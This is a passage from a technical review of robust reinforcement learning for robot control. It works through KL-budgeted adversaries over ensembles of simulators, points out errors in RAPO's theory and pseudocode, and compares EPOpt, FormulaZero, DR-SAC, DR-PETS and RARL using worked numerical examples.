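From this they conclude that ε is a well-founded control for trading performance against robustness. But at γ = 0.99 the bound is 9,900√(2ε), and no return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative for any ε above about 0.00005. Their proof also replaces √(ε/2) with the looser √(2ε). Keeping √(ε/2) would halve the bound and raise the threshold to 0.0002, which is still tiny. The bound for κ does not have the multiplier of 9,900, because the adversary chooses the model weights once per episode.

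### One joint budget or two separate ones

Kim and Sreenath present κ and ε as two parts of a single budget B. Let P be the joint distribution that draws a model from ρ and then a run from that model, and let Q be the adversary's version. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

D(Q‖P) = D(w‖ρ) + Σₖ wₖ D(Qₖ‖Pₖ),

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the distributions of runs under model k, before and after the adversary's changes. If the weights move by at most 0.1 nats and each model's runs by at most 0.2, the total is at most 0.3. An engineer can therefore pick B and divide it, with a larger share for κ if the main doubt is about which model is right. With γ = 0.99, a share of 0.2 nats for each run corresponds to 0.002 per step.

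The chain rule is correct, but the theorem that Kim and Sreenath build on it is not. They consider an adversary with the single constraint D(Q‖P) ≤ B and claim that the solution has two separate tilts, β for the models and η for the runs. A single constraint has only one multiplier, λ. The worst Q is proportional to P exp(−R/λ), where R is the return of the run, so both tilts equal 1/λ. The proof correctly sets η = 1/λ but incorrectly sets β = λ.

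The mistake changes the answer. The formula in the theorem is the maximum, over β and η, of

−(1/β) log Σₖ ρₖ exp(−β hₖ(η)) − B/β,

where hₖ(η) = −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηR)], with R averaged over runs from Pₖ. Since hₖ(η) falls as η grows, the maximum is always at η = 0, where hₖ is the ordinary average return. The formula then describes an adversary that can change only the model weights.

Suppose a policy earns 1 for staying upright and 0 for falling, and gusts make it fall in half its runs under each of two models. With B = 0.0823 nats, the joint adversary can make the gusts worse and cut the expected return to 0.3. The theorem's formula still gives 0.5, because it only covers reweighting the models, and both have the same expected return.

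Two tilts do appear when there are two constraints, D(w‖ρ) ≤ κ and Σₖ wₖ D(Qₖ‖Pₖ) ≤ ε. The robust value is then the maximum over β and η of

−(1/β) log Σₖ ρₖ exp(−β hₖ(η)) − κ/β − ε/η.

The term ε/η stops the maximum from always moving to η = 0. If each model's runs have their own limit, instead of one limit on the weighted average, each model also has its own η. With separate constraints ε and κ, someone who has measured the wind carefully but never weighed the robot can set ε to zero and keep κ positive. A joint budget does not allow this, because the adversary will use it for whichever change lowers the return most.

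RAPO's training loop enforces its two limits separately, so the error in the theorem does not affect the algorithm. In the same appendix, Kim and Sreenath suggest an alternative to a fixed split, which is to adjust the tilt during training by adding a multiple of D(w‖ρ) − κ to β. The multiple should be subtracted, because adding it raises β when the divergence is over budget, which increases the divergence further. RAPO's pseudocode avoids this problem by finding β with bisection.

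The split of B is also a poor guide to setting ε in RAPO, because RAPO's transition adversary only reweights the simulators at each step and can't change the dynamics within any of them. Sweeping κ with the transition adversary switched off, then sweeping ε at the chosen κ, would show what each budget contributes.

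## Training the policy against the weighted ensemble

Once the engineer has an ensemble, a prior and a KL budget, each training iteration scores the current policy under each model, solves for the adversary's weights, and improves the policy on models sampled according to those weights.

```
repeat:
    for each model k:
        h[k] = estimated return of the current policy under model k
    w = solve(ρ, h, κ)
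    run episodes, drawing model k with probability w[k] for each one
    update the policy and critic by PPO on those episodes
```

The `solve` routine uses bisection to turn scores into weights. The weights stay fixed while PPO updates the policy, even though the worst-case weights depend on the policy. RAPO follows the same outline but implements each step differently, and some of the differences change the objective.

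### Why constant weights give the right gradient

Let θ be the parameters of the policy network, Jₖ(θ) its expected return under model k, and w*(θ) the worst weights within the budget. The robust value is R(θ) = Σₖ w*ₖ(θ) Jₖ(θ), and the product rule gives

∇R = Σₖ w*ₖ ∇Jₖ + Σₖ Jₖ ∇w*ₖ.

The first sum is the gradient with the weights held constant. The second is the effect of the adversary's response, and it is zero. Suppose the returns stay at their current values and only the weights respond to a small change in θ. The new weights are still within the budget, so they can't give a lower average return than w*, which minimizes it. The average is therefore at a minimum at the current θ, so its derivative there is zero.

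Danskin's theorem makes this argument precise without assuming that the weights change smoothly. It requires that the set of allowed weights is closed and bounded, that the returns have continuous derivatives, and that only one choice of weights gives the worst case.

In the four-model example, policy A returns 100, 90, 70 and 20, and at κ = 0.1 the weights are 0.15, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.45. Suppose a small change to the policy raises its return under model 4 by 1 point and lowers its return under model 1 by 2. The robust value rises by about 0.14, but the average under the prior falls by 0.25 points, so domain randomization would reject the change.

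The theorem's last condition fails when models tie by giving equal returns. Suppose a policy has one adjustable setting x and returns 50 + x if the robot is light and 50 − x if it is heavy. With equal prior weights and a KL budget of 0.0823 nats, the adversary can put up to 0.7 on either model, so the robust value is 50 − 0.4|x|. This function has a sharp peak at x = 0, where every allowed set of weights gives the same return. Training with a learning rate of 0.1 from x = 0.02 moves x to −0.02 and back repeatedly, and the weights on the light and heavy models switch between (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) each time. Such ties are common late in training because robust training raises the lowest returns at the expense of the higher ones.

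The swapping does little harm here because x stays within 0.02 of the best value. A smaller learning rate would bring it closer. Small steps can also prevent worse cycles. In the two-stair example, a trainer that switches straight to the best memoryless policy for the current weights alternates between the two gaits forever. When the policy uses the light gait on both stairs, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Under those weights, a policy that uses the light gait with probabilities q₁ and q₂ on the two stairs has a success rate of 0.3q₁q₂ + 0.7(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). At q₁ = q₂ = 1, the slope in each probability is 0.3, so gradient training keeps the light gait. No memoryless policy has a higher worst-case success rate.

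Wrong weights are a more serious problem. If the scores are inaccurate, the weights may satisfy the KL budget without being the worst-case weights. The policy's average return under them is then only an upper bound on its robust value, and training that raises this bound may not raise the robust value.

### One update of RAPO

RAPO starts with the model weights equal to the prior. Each update in Kim and Sreenath's pseudocode then goes as follows.

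1. The policy runs in the nominal simulator, and the program records each state, action and reward, along with a flag d that is 1 if the episode ended and 0 otherwise.
2. From each recorded state and action, all K simulators take one step. The program draws m of the resulting next states according to the weights w, and the critic estimates their values.
3. AdvNet takes the state, and optionally the action, and predicts a tilt η for the transition adversary. A bisection then adjusts η to meet the KL budget ε.
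4. The program computes the robust target y = r + γ(1 − d)v, where v is a soft minimum of the m next-state values:

   v = −(1/η) log[ (1/m) Σⱼ exp(−η V(s′ⱼ)) ] − ε/η.

5. A few gradient steps update AdvNet, and PPO then makes several passes over the batch to update the policy and critic.
6. On a subsample of the recorded states and actions, all K simulators take another step. Model k's score hₖ is the critic's average value for its next states, and a second bisection turns the scores into weights for the next update.

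The random draw in the second step is unnecessary because the simulators have already produced all K next states. With 16 equally weighted models, 16 draws include only about 10 different models on average. Kim and Sreenath point out that the draw also biases v upwards, because the logarithm is concave. They suggest subtracting c/η, with c roughly √(log(1/ξ)/m) for an acceptable error probability ξ. For m = 16 and ξ = 5%, c is 0.43. The correction has the same form as ε/η, so it would act like an extra 0.43 nats of budget at every step. Using the exact sum Σₖ wₖ exp(−ηV(s′ₖ)) would remove both the noise and the need for a correction.

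Kim and Sreenath's test suggests that the noise matters only when m is very small. On Hopper, with K = 16, the normalised return was 0.74 for m = 4 and 0.77 for both m = 16 and m = 32. The standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

### What nominal rollouts leave out

In the general loop, a heavy robot with a weight of 0.45 generates about 45% of the episodes, while in RAPO it generates none. RAPO's model weights affect the policy only through the targets, by lowering the estimated value of actions that lead to bad next states in high-weight models.

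PPO usually estimates how good an action was by *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which adds up one-step errors along the recorded run. Kim and Sreenath's pseudocode calls for a robust version of GAE without giving its formula. The natural version uses the errors yₜ − V(sₜ). If it adds them up with no decay apart from the discount, the advantage of the first action is

nominal return − V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ (vₜ − V(sₜ₊₁)).

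The first two terms are what ordinary PPO would compute. At each step, the sum adds the gap between the soft minimum over the ensemble and the critic's value for the state the nominal simulator reached. RAPO therefore trains on nominal runs, corrected for how much worse the next step could have gone.

This differs from the stated objective because the targets mix the models again at every step. Even a perfect critic would learn a step-level value. In the ten-step survival example, with equal weights and ε = 0, that value is about 1 instead of 5.

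The nominal runs also weaken the theoretical case for the policy update. Kim and Sreenath base it on a robust version of the *performance difference lemma*, which expresses the gain from changing policies as an average of the old policy's advantages. In their appendix, they average over states that the new policy visits under its own worst-case dynamics and state the result as an equality, but it is a lower bound. The advantages assume the next-state distribution that is worst for the old policy, so the next state's expected value under the old policy's value function is at least as high with the new policy's worst-case dynamics. A lower bound would still be enough to guarantee improvement if RAPO averaged over the states that the new policy visits under those dynamics, but it averages over states from nominal runs, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

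The design needs only one stream of ordinary rollouts, and comparing all the simulators from the same state reduces the noise. But the general loop is simpler and follows the gradient of the stated objective directly.

### AdvNet and the missing term

AdvNet is meant to avoid searching for η at every state and action, but both versions of Kim and Sreenath's pseudocode still run a bisection on every prediction. Both versions then use a *straight-through estimator*, which calculates the target with the bisection's η but passes the gradient to AdvNet as if AdvNet's prediction had been used.

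If the bisection always finds the η that exactly uses up the budget, AdvNet's prediction has no effect on the target. If the bisection only lowers values of η that exceed the budget, AdvNet's prediction affects the target only when it is below the limit. In either case, the bisection takes little compute because it reuses critic values the program has already computed. Forty halvings over 16 values take 640 exponentials, which is less work than evaluating even a small critic on the 16 next states.

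The appendix pseudocode leaves the ε/η term out of the target, but the term affects how cautious the policy becomes. If the target includes it, v is the robust value of the sampled next states; otherwise v is the penalised minimum, which is higher by ε/η.

When the budget ε is small and the next-state values have standard deviation σ, the version with the term lowers the target's next-state value by about √(2ε)σ, and the version without it lowers it by half as much. Leaving out the term therefore has roughly the same effect as dividing ε by four. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the reductions are about 0.045 and 0.022 per step, which add up to about 4.4 and 2.2 points of return at γ = 0.99 if σ is the same at every step. Kim and Sreenath don't specify which version produced their results, so someone repeating the experiments with the same ε could get half or twice the intended reduction.

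AdvNet minimises the average target plus a penalty that applies when the KL divergence D exceeds ε. Whether this loss makes sense depends on how v changes with η:

- with the term, dv/dη = (ε − D)/η²;
- without it, dv/dη = −D/η².

With the term, v is highest at the correct η, so minimising v pushes AdvNet away from it. If η is below the correct value, AdvNet would lower it towards zero, where ε/η grows without limit. If the bisection has already found the correct η, the slopes of v and the penalty are both zero, so AdvNet learns nothing.

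The loss suits the appendix version better. In that version, v falls as η rises, so AdvNet learns to raise η, and the penalty is meant to limit the increase. But the straight-through estimator evaluates the penalty at the η found by bisection, where the divergence never exceeds the budget, so the penalty never takes effect. AdvNet's prediction can therefore keep rising, but the target is still as intended for that version because bisection limits the η it uses.

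A consistent design would keep the term in the target and train AdvNet to match the η found by bisection, an option Kim and Sreenath mention. They also compare the full version with one that has no AdvNet and solves for η by root finding. They attribute the weaker results of the version without AdvNet to its limited number of root-finding iterations, but the full version also relies on a numerical search.

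### What the model scores measure

Kim and Sreenath define a model's score using the policy's value function under that model. Their algorithm has only one critic, so every model gets its score from the same value function after a single simulator step. An exact formula shows when this works. Let p₀ be the nominal model and V₀ the policy's value function under it. If the reward depends only on the state and action,

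J(π, pₖ) − J(π, p₀) = γ/(1 − γ) × E[V₀(s′ₖ) − V₀(s′₀)],

where s′ₖ and s′₀ are next states under model k and the nominal model. The average is over the states and actions in runs under model k, with later steps discounted. At γ = 0.99, an average loss of 0.1 per step adds up to 9.9 points of return. Leaving out the multiplier doesn't change the weights under a KL budget.

RAPO's score instead averages over nominal runs. If model k is close to the nominal one, runs under the two models visit similar states and the approximation is good. It is least reliable for the models that cause the worst failures, because the robot reaches states under those models that it never reaches in the nominal runs.

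Suppose a cart stays in the middle of a table under the nominal model and drifts 1 cm to the right at every step under another. The policy does nothing to correct the drift, and the cart falls off at 6 cm. All the recorded states are at the centre. A critic trained only on these states will probably give almost the same value 1 cm away, which is as far as one step of drift moves the cart. The drifting model then gets nearly the same score as the nominal one, although every run under it ends at the sixth step. Random actions and varied starting positions would spread out the recorded states and reduce the problem.

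The scores also leave out the reward for the step itself. This is fine if the reward depends only on the state and action, as in Kim and Sreenath's definitions. But if the simulator rewards the distance actually covered, a heavy robot loses reward immediately and its score doesn't include that loss. Their heatmaps of value across parameter scales do include a reward that can vary with the model, but like the scores, they are computed from one simulator step and the trained critic, so they can't be used to detect errors in the critic's values for distant states.

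### Training failures and how to spot them

*Noisy scores* waste part of the KL budget. Suppose the true scores have standard deviation σ across models, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation τ. For a small budget, the weights then lower the true average score by only a fraction

σ/√(σ² + τ²)

of what the adversary could achieve with perfect scores. If the noise is as large as the real differences, the fraction is 71%, and if it is three times as large, 32%. The rest of the budget moves weight to models that only looked bad.

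Scoring the models on two separate batches gives an estimate of this fraction. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about σ²/(σ² + τ²), and its square root is the fraction. Another check is to solve for the weights on one batch and use them to average the scores on the other. If the weighted average falls much further below the prior average on the first batch than on the second, the adversary is mostly fitting noise.

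RAPO reduces the noise in comparisons between models by stepping all the models from the same states. For example, suppose critic values have a standard deviation of 10 across states, but the difference between two models at the same state has a standard deviation of only 0.2. With 256 states, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.01. It would be about 0.9 if each model had its own random states.

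Averaging the scores over time also reduces noise. A moving average that gives each new score a weight of 0.1 reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to about 23% of its original value, but it lags the policy by about nine updates. Kim and Sreenath report using moving averages, though their pseudocode doesn't include them.

*Critic errors* are harder to detect, because repeated scoring reproduces the same error and the two batches agree. The best check is to run some full episodes under each model and compare the models' ranking by return with their ranking by critic score. If the rankings disagree, using the returns as scores corrects the weights. The critic still needs data from the difficult states before its targets there are reliable, so part of the training batch should come from episodes under the weighted models. Giving the critic the physical parameters as an extra input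 would also let it predict different values for light and heavy robots in the same posture. The policy wouldn't need this input, so it could still run on a robot of unknown mass.

Full returns are also noisy. If returns under one model have a standard deviation of 20 points across episodes, the mean of five episodes has a standard error of about 9. That is precise enough to identify policy A's worst model, which is 50 points below the next, but not to rank its best two, which are 10 points apart.

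If the two batches agree on the scores, noise is not causing the *oscillating weights*. In that case, a simple remedy is to move only part of the way to the new weights, for example by adding 80% of the old weights to 20% of the new. The mixed weights stay within the KL budget because the set of allowed weights is convex. In the two-robot example, the alternating weights average to (0.5, 0.5), where the gains and losses from changing x cancel. The drawback of changing the weights more slowly is that the policy has longer to get worse on a model before that model gains weight.

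RAPO takes K simulator steps for every sample to compute its targets. With 16 models and 2,048 recorded transitions per update, that adds 32,768 steps to the 2,048 in the rollout, for a total of 34,816 before scoring. The general loop needs only the rollout and scoring steps. Scoring 16 models with five episodes of 1,000 steps each takes 80,000 steps, so scoring every ten updates brings the loop's average to about 10,000 steps per update, including the rollout. RAPO's steps are easy to run in parallel, so the gap in wall-clock time may be smaller on a GPU. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that RAPO needs more computation per update than PPO.

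### A KL limit on a continuous family of models

*Distributionally Robust Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertain Dynamics via Relative Entropy Trust-Regions* (Abdulsamad, Dorau and colleagues, 2021) replaces the finite ensemble with a Gaussian distribution over the dynamics parameters. The adversary can change this distribution within a KL budget, and the worst-case distribution is again the nominal one multiplied by an exponential of the values. The method alternates between finding the worst distribution for the current policy and improving the policy against it. A second KL limit keeps each new policy close to the last one, much as PPO limits its updates.

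The continuous family brings a problem that a finite ensemble doesn't have. The costs are quadratic, so they grow without limit as the parameters move away from their nominal values. If the tilt is too strong, the exponential of the cost grows faster than the Gaussian shrinks, and no worst-case Gaussian exists. Abdulsamad and colleagues deal with this by moving the adversary in small steps, with an extra KL limit between each distribution and the next, until it reaches the full budget. The same limit would be another way to slow down oscillating weights in an ensemble. The new weights would then be proportional to

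ρₖᵃ × (old wₖ)¹⁻ᵃ × exp(−b hₖ),

where the two KL limits determine a and b.

As with RAPO, the algorithm doesn't exactly match the objective. The original problem has a single distribution over the parameters, but the algorithm lets the adversary choose a different one at every time step. The adversary has one budget for the whole run, so it can concentrate its changes where they do the most damage. Abdulsamad and colleagues list this variation over time as a limitation, because errors in a fixed model don't change from step to step in that way.

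Simulations of a mass on a spring and a small car compared the robust controller with an ordinary one that accounted for the nominal uncertainty but had no adversary. The ordinary controller did better close to the nominal distribution, but its costs rose quickly further away. On the spring system, it overshot the target badly under the worst-case dynamics, while the robust controller's behaviour barely changed. However, the adversary had designed those dynamics against the ordinary controller, so the test doesn't show how the robust controller handles dynamics designed against it.

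The budgets were very large, at 750 nats for the spring system and 500 for the car. The spring budget averages about 10 nats for each of the run's 74 transitions, enough to shift the mean of a Gaussian by 4.5 standard deviations. An adversary reweighting 16 equally likely models can use at most 2.77 nats.

### Reweighting opponents during a race

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *FormulaZero*, apply limited reweighting to racing cars. Their weights are on ten types of opponent, so the uncertainty is about how the other car will drive. They also limit the χ² divergence instead of KL. For adversarial weights q and current beliefs w, this is

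Σₖ qₖ²/wₖ − 1.

A χ² limit can reduce a model's weight to exactly zero, which a KL limit never does below its ceiling.

The software computes the adversary's weights while the car is driving. At each planning step, it draws eight opponents from its belief distribution, estimates the cost of each candidate path against them, and finds the worst-case weights by bisection. It then picks the path with the lowest robust cost. Meanwhile, it updates the belief distribution by comparing the opponent's movements with those each type would make.

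Sinha and colleagues simulated 400 races at each of six budgets, with and without belief updates. The table shows five of those budgets. The second column is the share of measured times to collision in races without belief updates that were below half a second.

| χ² budget | Close calls | Win rate with fixed beliefs | Win rate with updated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 7.9% | 59% | 59% |
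| 1.6 | 4.8% | 54% | 59% |
| 3.2 | 5.4% | 50% | 57% |
| 6 | 5.5% | 51% | 59% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 50% | 59% |

With fixed beliefs, a larger budget made the car more cautious, and it won fewer races. Updating the beliefs restored most of those wins. Close calls were least frequent at a budget of 1.6, but the differences among the four larger budgets are within the margin of error. Putting all the weight on one of eight different draws requires a χ² divergence of 7, so a budget of 8 selects the worst draw.

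The belief updates also helped against two hand-written opponents outside the ten types. At the largest budget, they raised the win rate from 48% to 72% against one and from 57% to 74% against the other. In tests with physical one-tenth-scale cars, the software needed about four times as many observations to identify the opponent as in simulation.

One could apply the same idea to an ensemble of dynamics models by updating the prior as the robot moves. FormulaZero can respond to new beliefs immediately because it recalculates the cost of each path at every planning step. A policy network trained against one prior can't do this unless it receives the current model probabilities, or enough recent history to infer them.

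## Choosing between this adversary and others

KL-limited weights are meant for an engineer who has several plausible models and doesn't know which one is right. Bisection finds the adversary's best response exactly and with little compute, and the adversary can only mix models that the engineer has already accepted. It helps little when the models' returns hardly differ or when all the models share the same mistake, and it can do harm when one of them is broken.

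### Doing without an adversary

Domain randomization, the case κ = 0, needs no scores, tilt or budget.

An engineer can train this way first and then check whether an adversary is worth adding. Suppose the resulting policy has the highest average return of any policy, and its returns under the individual models span R points. A policy's robust value never exceeds its average, so no other policy can have a robust value above this policy's average. By the Pinsker bound, this policy's robust value is at most R√(κ/2) below its average. Robust training can therefore raise the robust value by no more than R√(κ/2). With R = 5 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 1.1 points, which is rarely enough to justify adding the adversary. For policy A in the four-model example, the limit is 17.9 points, and switching to policy B gains 5.1.

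Domain randomization is also the right choice when only average performance matters. A company with a large fleet and inexpensive failures may care only about total output. If it has measured how common each type of robot is, it has no reason to train on different proportions.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) compared domain randomization with adversarial training on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each of the 200 training iterations sampled 240 models that varied in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The randomized policy trained on all the sampled runs, and the adversarial policy trained only on the worst tenth. In tests across a grid of masses and frictions, the adversarial policy kept high returns over a wider range and did clearly better on the 10th percentile of returns under each model.

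### Training on the worst fraction of models

EPOpt maximises CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of the prior. It estimates this by running one episode in each sampled model and discarding the episodes with returns above the α-quantile, then updates the policy on the rest. With α = 0.1, it keeps 24 of 240 episodes.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested several fractions on Hopper. The standard deviations and percentiles in the table are calculated across the test models, so they show how a policy's return varied with the dynamics.

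| Fraction trained on | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 665 | 1527 | 1833 |
| 0.3 | 3121 | 706 | 1461 | 1635 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 |

Going from the worst half to the worst tenth more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 2%. Going further, to the worst twentieth, lowered both, possibly because each update then used only 12 episodes.

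Every policy in the table trained on all the episodes for its first 100 iterations. When Rajeswaran and colleagues used a small fraction of the episodes from the start, learning was unstable. They attribute this to the update mostly making bad runs less likely, which may restrict the exploration needed to find good ones. The same precaution makes sense for a KL adversary, which could start with κ = 0 and reach its full budget later.

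A CVaR adversary and a KL adversary can weight the models differently even when their levels match. The CVaR level α = 0.5 corresponds to a KL budget of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Policy A has returns of 100, 90, 70 and 20 under the four models. Against it, the CVaR adversary uses weights of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which give an average return of 45. The KL adversary uses weights of about 0.03, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.80, which give an average of 32.

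CVaR at this level caps each model's weight at twice its prior weight. The KL set contains all the weightings that satisfy this cap and some that exceed it, since KL limits only the average log ratio. Putting 0.80 on model 4 contributes 0.93 nats, and the other three models, weighted below their priors, contribute negative terms that bring the total down to 0.69. Matching the CVaR value of 45 for policy A would require a KL budget of about 0.30 nats.

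The difference can change which policy ranks highest. The next table adds policy B, which returns 75, 70, 65 and 50, and policy C, which returns 55 under every model.

| Adversary | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 65 | 55 | A |
| CVaR, worst half | 45 | 57.5 | 55 | B |
| KL budget of log 2 | 32 | 53.6 | 55 | C |
| Worst model only | 20 | 50 | 55 | C |

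CVaR is the better choice when an engineer doesn't trust every model in the ensemble, because it caps the weight on each one. With 16 equally likely models, CVaR on the worst half can put at most 12.5% of the weight on any one model. A KL budget of log 2 allows up to 49%, so a single model with unrealistically weak motors could take up nearly half the training.

The KL adversary's weights change more smoothly than CVaR's. CVaR ignores every model above the cutoff, so if two models near the cutoff had almost the same return, a little noise in the returns would move a weight of 0.5 from one to the other. Under the KL adversary's tilt for policy A, two models whose returns differ by one point have weights that differ by only about 4%. The KL adversary also keeps a small weight on models where the policy does well, so training is less likely to ruin its performance on them.

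Another weakness of EPOpt is that its algorithm takes the worst tenth of the episodes, while its stated objective takes the worst tenth of the models. Unlike the stated objective, the algorithm can't distinguish a policy that falls in a tenth of its runs because of gusts from one that always falls under one model in ten, because in both cases the worst tenth of the episodes consists entirely of falls. Running several episodes per model and sorting the models by their average returns would fix this, but would require more simulation. The problem was probably mild in the Hopper tests, where Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the variation within a model to different starting conditions.

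Two other experiments by Rajeswaran and colleagues are relevant to any ensemble method. In one, every training model had the same torso mass while the other three parameters varied. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though narrower than when training also varied the mass. In the other, the sampled models started far from the simulated target robot, and the distribution was updated by Bayes' rule after each episode on the target. After five episodes the policy could hop to the end of a run without falling, and after eleven it was good. They estimate that training from scratch on the target would take more than 20,000 episodes. A KL adversary could use the updated distribution as its prior.

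These results are now ten years old. RAPO addresses the same problem but replaces EPOpt's hard cutoff with exponential weights and its older policy-gradient algorithm, TRPO, with PPO.

### Letting an opponent pick the worst model at every step

A stricter adversary has no budget. In *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano (2022) trains three neural networks to predict the environment and a fourth, the adversary, to choose among them. At each simulated step, the adversary receives the state and the policy's action and picks the network that will generate the next state. It learns to minimize the policy's return.

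An optimal mixture adversary gives a lower bound on the policy's return under every model in the ensemble. A step-by-step KL adversary gives this bound only with a large budget. Against the mixture adversary, the drifting cart falls at the sixth step, as it does under either model alone.

The bound can also be useless. On the two stairs, the opponent can always make the current gait the wrong one, so every policy has a value of zero and training cannot raise that value.

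Foffano tested the method on three small tasks, with ten runs each, against a version without an opponent. The version with the opponent did far better on Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, and learned slightly faster at first on Pendulum. Some of the Cartpole gain may have nothing to do with the opponent, because the comparison version averaged the three networks' predictions, while the version with the opponent used one network's prediction at a time. Foffano also tried opponents that picked a network at random 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, and on Cartpole they all ended at about the same return as the opponent that never picked at random. Using one network at a time may therefore matter more than choosing the worst one.

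An adversary that picks the worst network also tends to pick inaccurate ones. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, one move leads into a hole with probability 20% and to the intended square with probability 60%. After 900 samples, all three networks gave the hole a probability above 90%, and the adversary picked the one that gave the intended square zero probability. A prior based on the likelihood of real transitions would have counted against that network, but this adversary has no prior.

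The method therefore suits an engineer who has a few carefully checked models, has no basis for weighting them, and needs a bound that holds for each one. Foffano's results are learning curves in the original environments, so they don't show whether the policies tolerate changed physics. The transition adversary in RAPO is a more recent version of the same idea, and it is milder because it can reweight the models' next states only within a budget.

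### A KL ball around the next state

When there are no rival models, only a log of data from one system, the adversary can distort the next-state distribution itself. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a KL ball around that distribution at every state and action. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards a policy for keeping its actions somewhat random as well as for its return.

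The worst-case value is the same kind of soft minimum as in RAPO's targets, including the ε/η term, and computing it requires several possible next states for each state and action. A set of simulators can supply these, but a log of a continuous system almost never contains the same state and action twice, so it gives only one next state for each pair. With one sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave V(s′) itself, so the adversary has no effect. Cui and colleagues solve this by training a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data like its training examples, and drawing several next states from it.

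DR-SAC uses a second network to predict the tilt for each state and action. RAPO's AdvNet does the same, but DR-SAC's network has a consistent loss. It *maximises* the average soft minimum, and a sufficiently flexible network does this by finding the best tilt at every point. On the tasks where Cui and colleagues compared this approach with solving for each tilt separately, training took less than 2% as long and gave similar or better robustness.

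The headline result is an average reward up to 9.8 times that of ordinary SAC in LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently. Both algorithms learned from the same million transitions, recorded at full engine power, and were then tested for 50 episodes each with the power of the main and side engines cut by 30%.

The ratio of 9.8 between DR-SAC's and SAC's average rewards at the 30% cut exaggerates the difference. With a 20% cut, DR-SAC averaged 240 and every other algorithm averaged less than 180. If DR-SAC earned no more than 240 at the 30% cut, SAC averaged less than 25 there, and dividing by such a small number inflates the ratio. The ratio also depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary because rewards in this game can be negative. If the averages were 240 and 24.5, adding 100 points to every episode would reduce the ratio from 9.8 to 2.7 without changing either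 policy's behavior.

Elsewhere the gains were smaller. When the length of a pendulum changed by 20%, DR-SAC did 35% better than SAC. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the damping in the back leg varied by up to 50%. DR-SAC's score stayed above 6,300 while SAC's fell below 5,950, a gap of about 6%. For the pendulum, Cui and colleagues tried ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 nats and chose 0.5 because it gave the best overall robustness. If they judged robustness on the same perturbations they report, the pendulum results somewhat overstate how robust DR-SAC is.

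The pendulum also shows the limit of KL uncertainty sets. Its true dynamics are deterministic, and a KL ball around a deterministic outcome contains only that outcome, however large the budget. The adversary can reweight outcomes only because the autoencoder generates slightly different next states each time. The autoencoder's errors therefore partly determine how much protection the policy gets and against what. An ensemble of simulators with different masses can instead represent a heavier pendulum directly.

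A KL ball around the next-state distribution is the better choice when the randomness itself, such as the strength of gusts, may change, or when only logged data is available. DR-SAC trained in 36 minutes on LunarLander, compared with 16 for SAC and 238 for RFQI, a 2022 robust method that uses total variation. RFQI was about as robust in some environments, but its extra training time is hard to justify now that DR-SAC is available.

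### Moving the models instead of the weights

All the adversaries so far choose among outcomes that some model already predicts. The Wasserstein set in DR-PETS, the method of Jesawada and colleagues, also contains dynamics near each network's predictions. For a small set of radius ε, their objective reduces to

average return over the networks − ε × √(average of gₖ²),

where gₖ measures how fast the return changes when network k's predicted dynamics change slightly.

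The KL adversary can only reweight the existing models, so for a small budget its penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the returns across the models. The Wasserstein adversary, in this approximation, keeps the weights equal and perturbs each model, so its penalty depends on how sensitive the return is to small changes in that model's dynamics. A Wasserstein set is therefore preferable when the learned networks are too similar. The KL penalty is then close to zero, but the Wasserstein penalty can still be large if small changes in the dynamics would sharply reduce the return.

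However, the benefits in tests were only modest. Jesawada and colleagues trained five networks for 100 episodes on the original versions of two tasks, then changed one physical parameter at a time and ran 50 simulations at each value. On a pendulum whose mass varied from half to one and a half times the original, they call the difference from PETS marginal. On Cartpole, both methods got sharply worse once the pole was longer than 0.6 m, compared with 0.5 m in training, but DR-PETS declined more gradually. Their abstract overstates this result by describing it as certified robustness where PETS deteriorates. The formula assumes that the return changes linearly across the whole set, and that assumption is least likely to hold for a pole near the point where control breaks down.

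DR-PETS also has no policy network. At every step, it plans a sequence of actions by sampling candidates and scoring them with the formula above, so the robot has to do the extra sensitivity calculations while it is moving. Jesawada and colleagues give no running times.

### Training an opponent that applies forces

An engineer may have only one simulator and no list of what could be wrong with it. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that listing every parameter that might differ is infeasible, and that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes motion. Their method, RARL, trains a second policy that applies forces to chosen parts of the robot to make it fail. The two policies take turns learning, with the other held fixed.

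Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies per task from different random seeds and compared them with policies trained by ordinary TRPO. On the four harder tasks, RARL had the higher mean return even with no disturbance in the test. The best policies from each method were closer. RARL's best policy scored 5,854 on Walker2d, against 5,418 for TRPO's, and 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah, but it was slightly behind on Hopper and Swimmer. They also changed the mass and friction after training and report that RARL's policies were significantly more robust to these changes.

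Forces can't reproduce every error, though. Hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53 kg, so making it 30% heavier is like pulling it down with a steady force of about 10 newtons, plus adding some inertia. RARL's adversary for Hopper can push only on the foot, so training doesn't include this change. RARL's policies may still cope with a heavier torso because they have learned to recover from disturbances in general.

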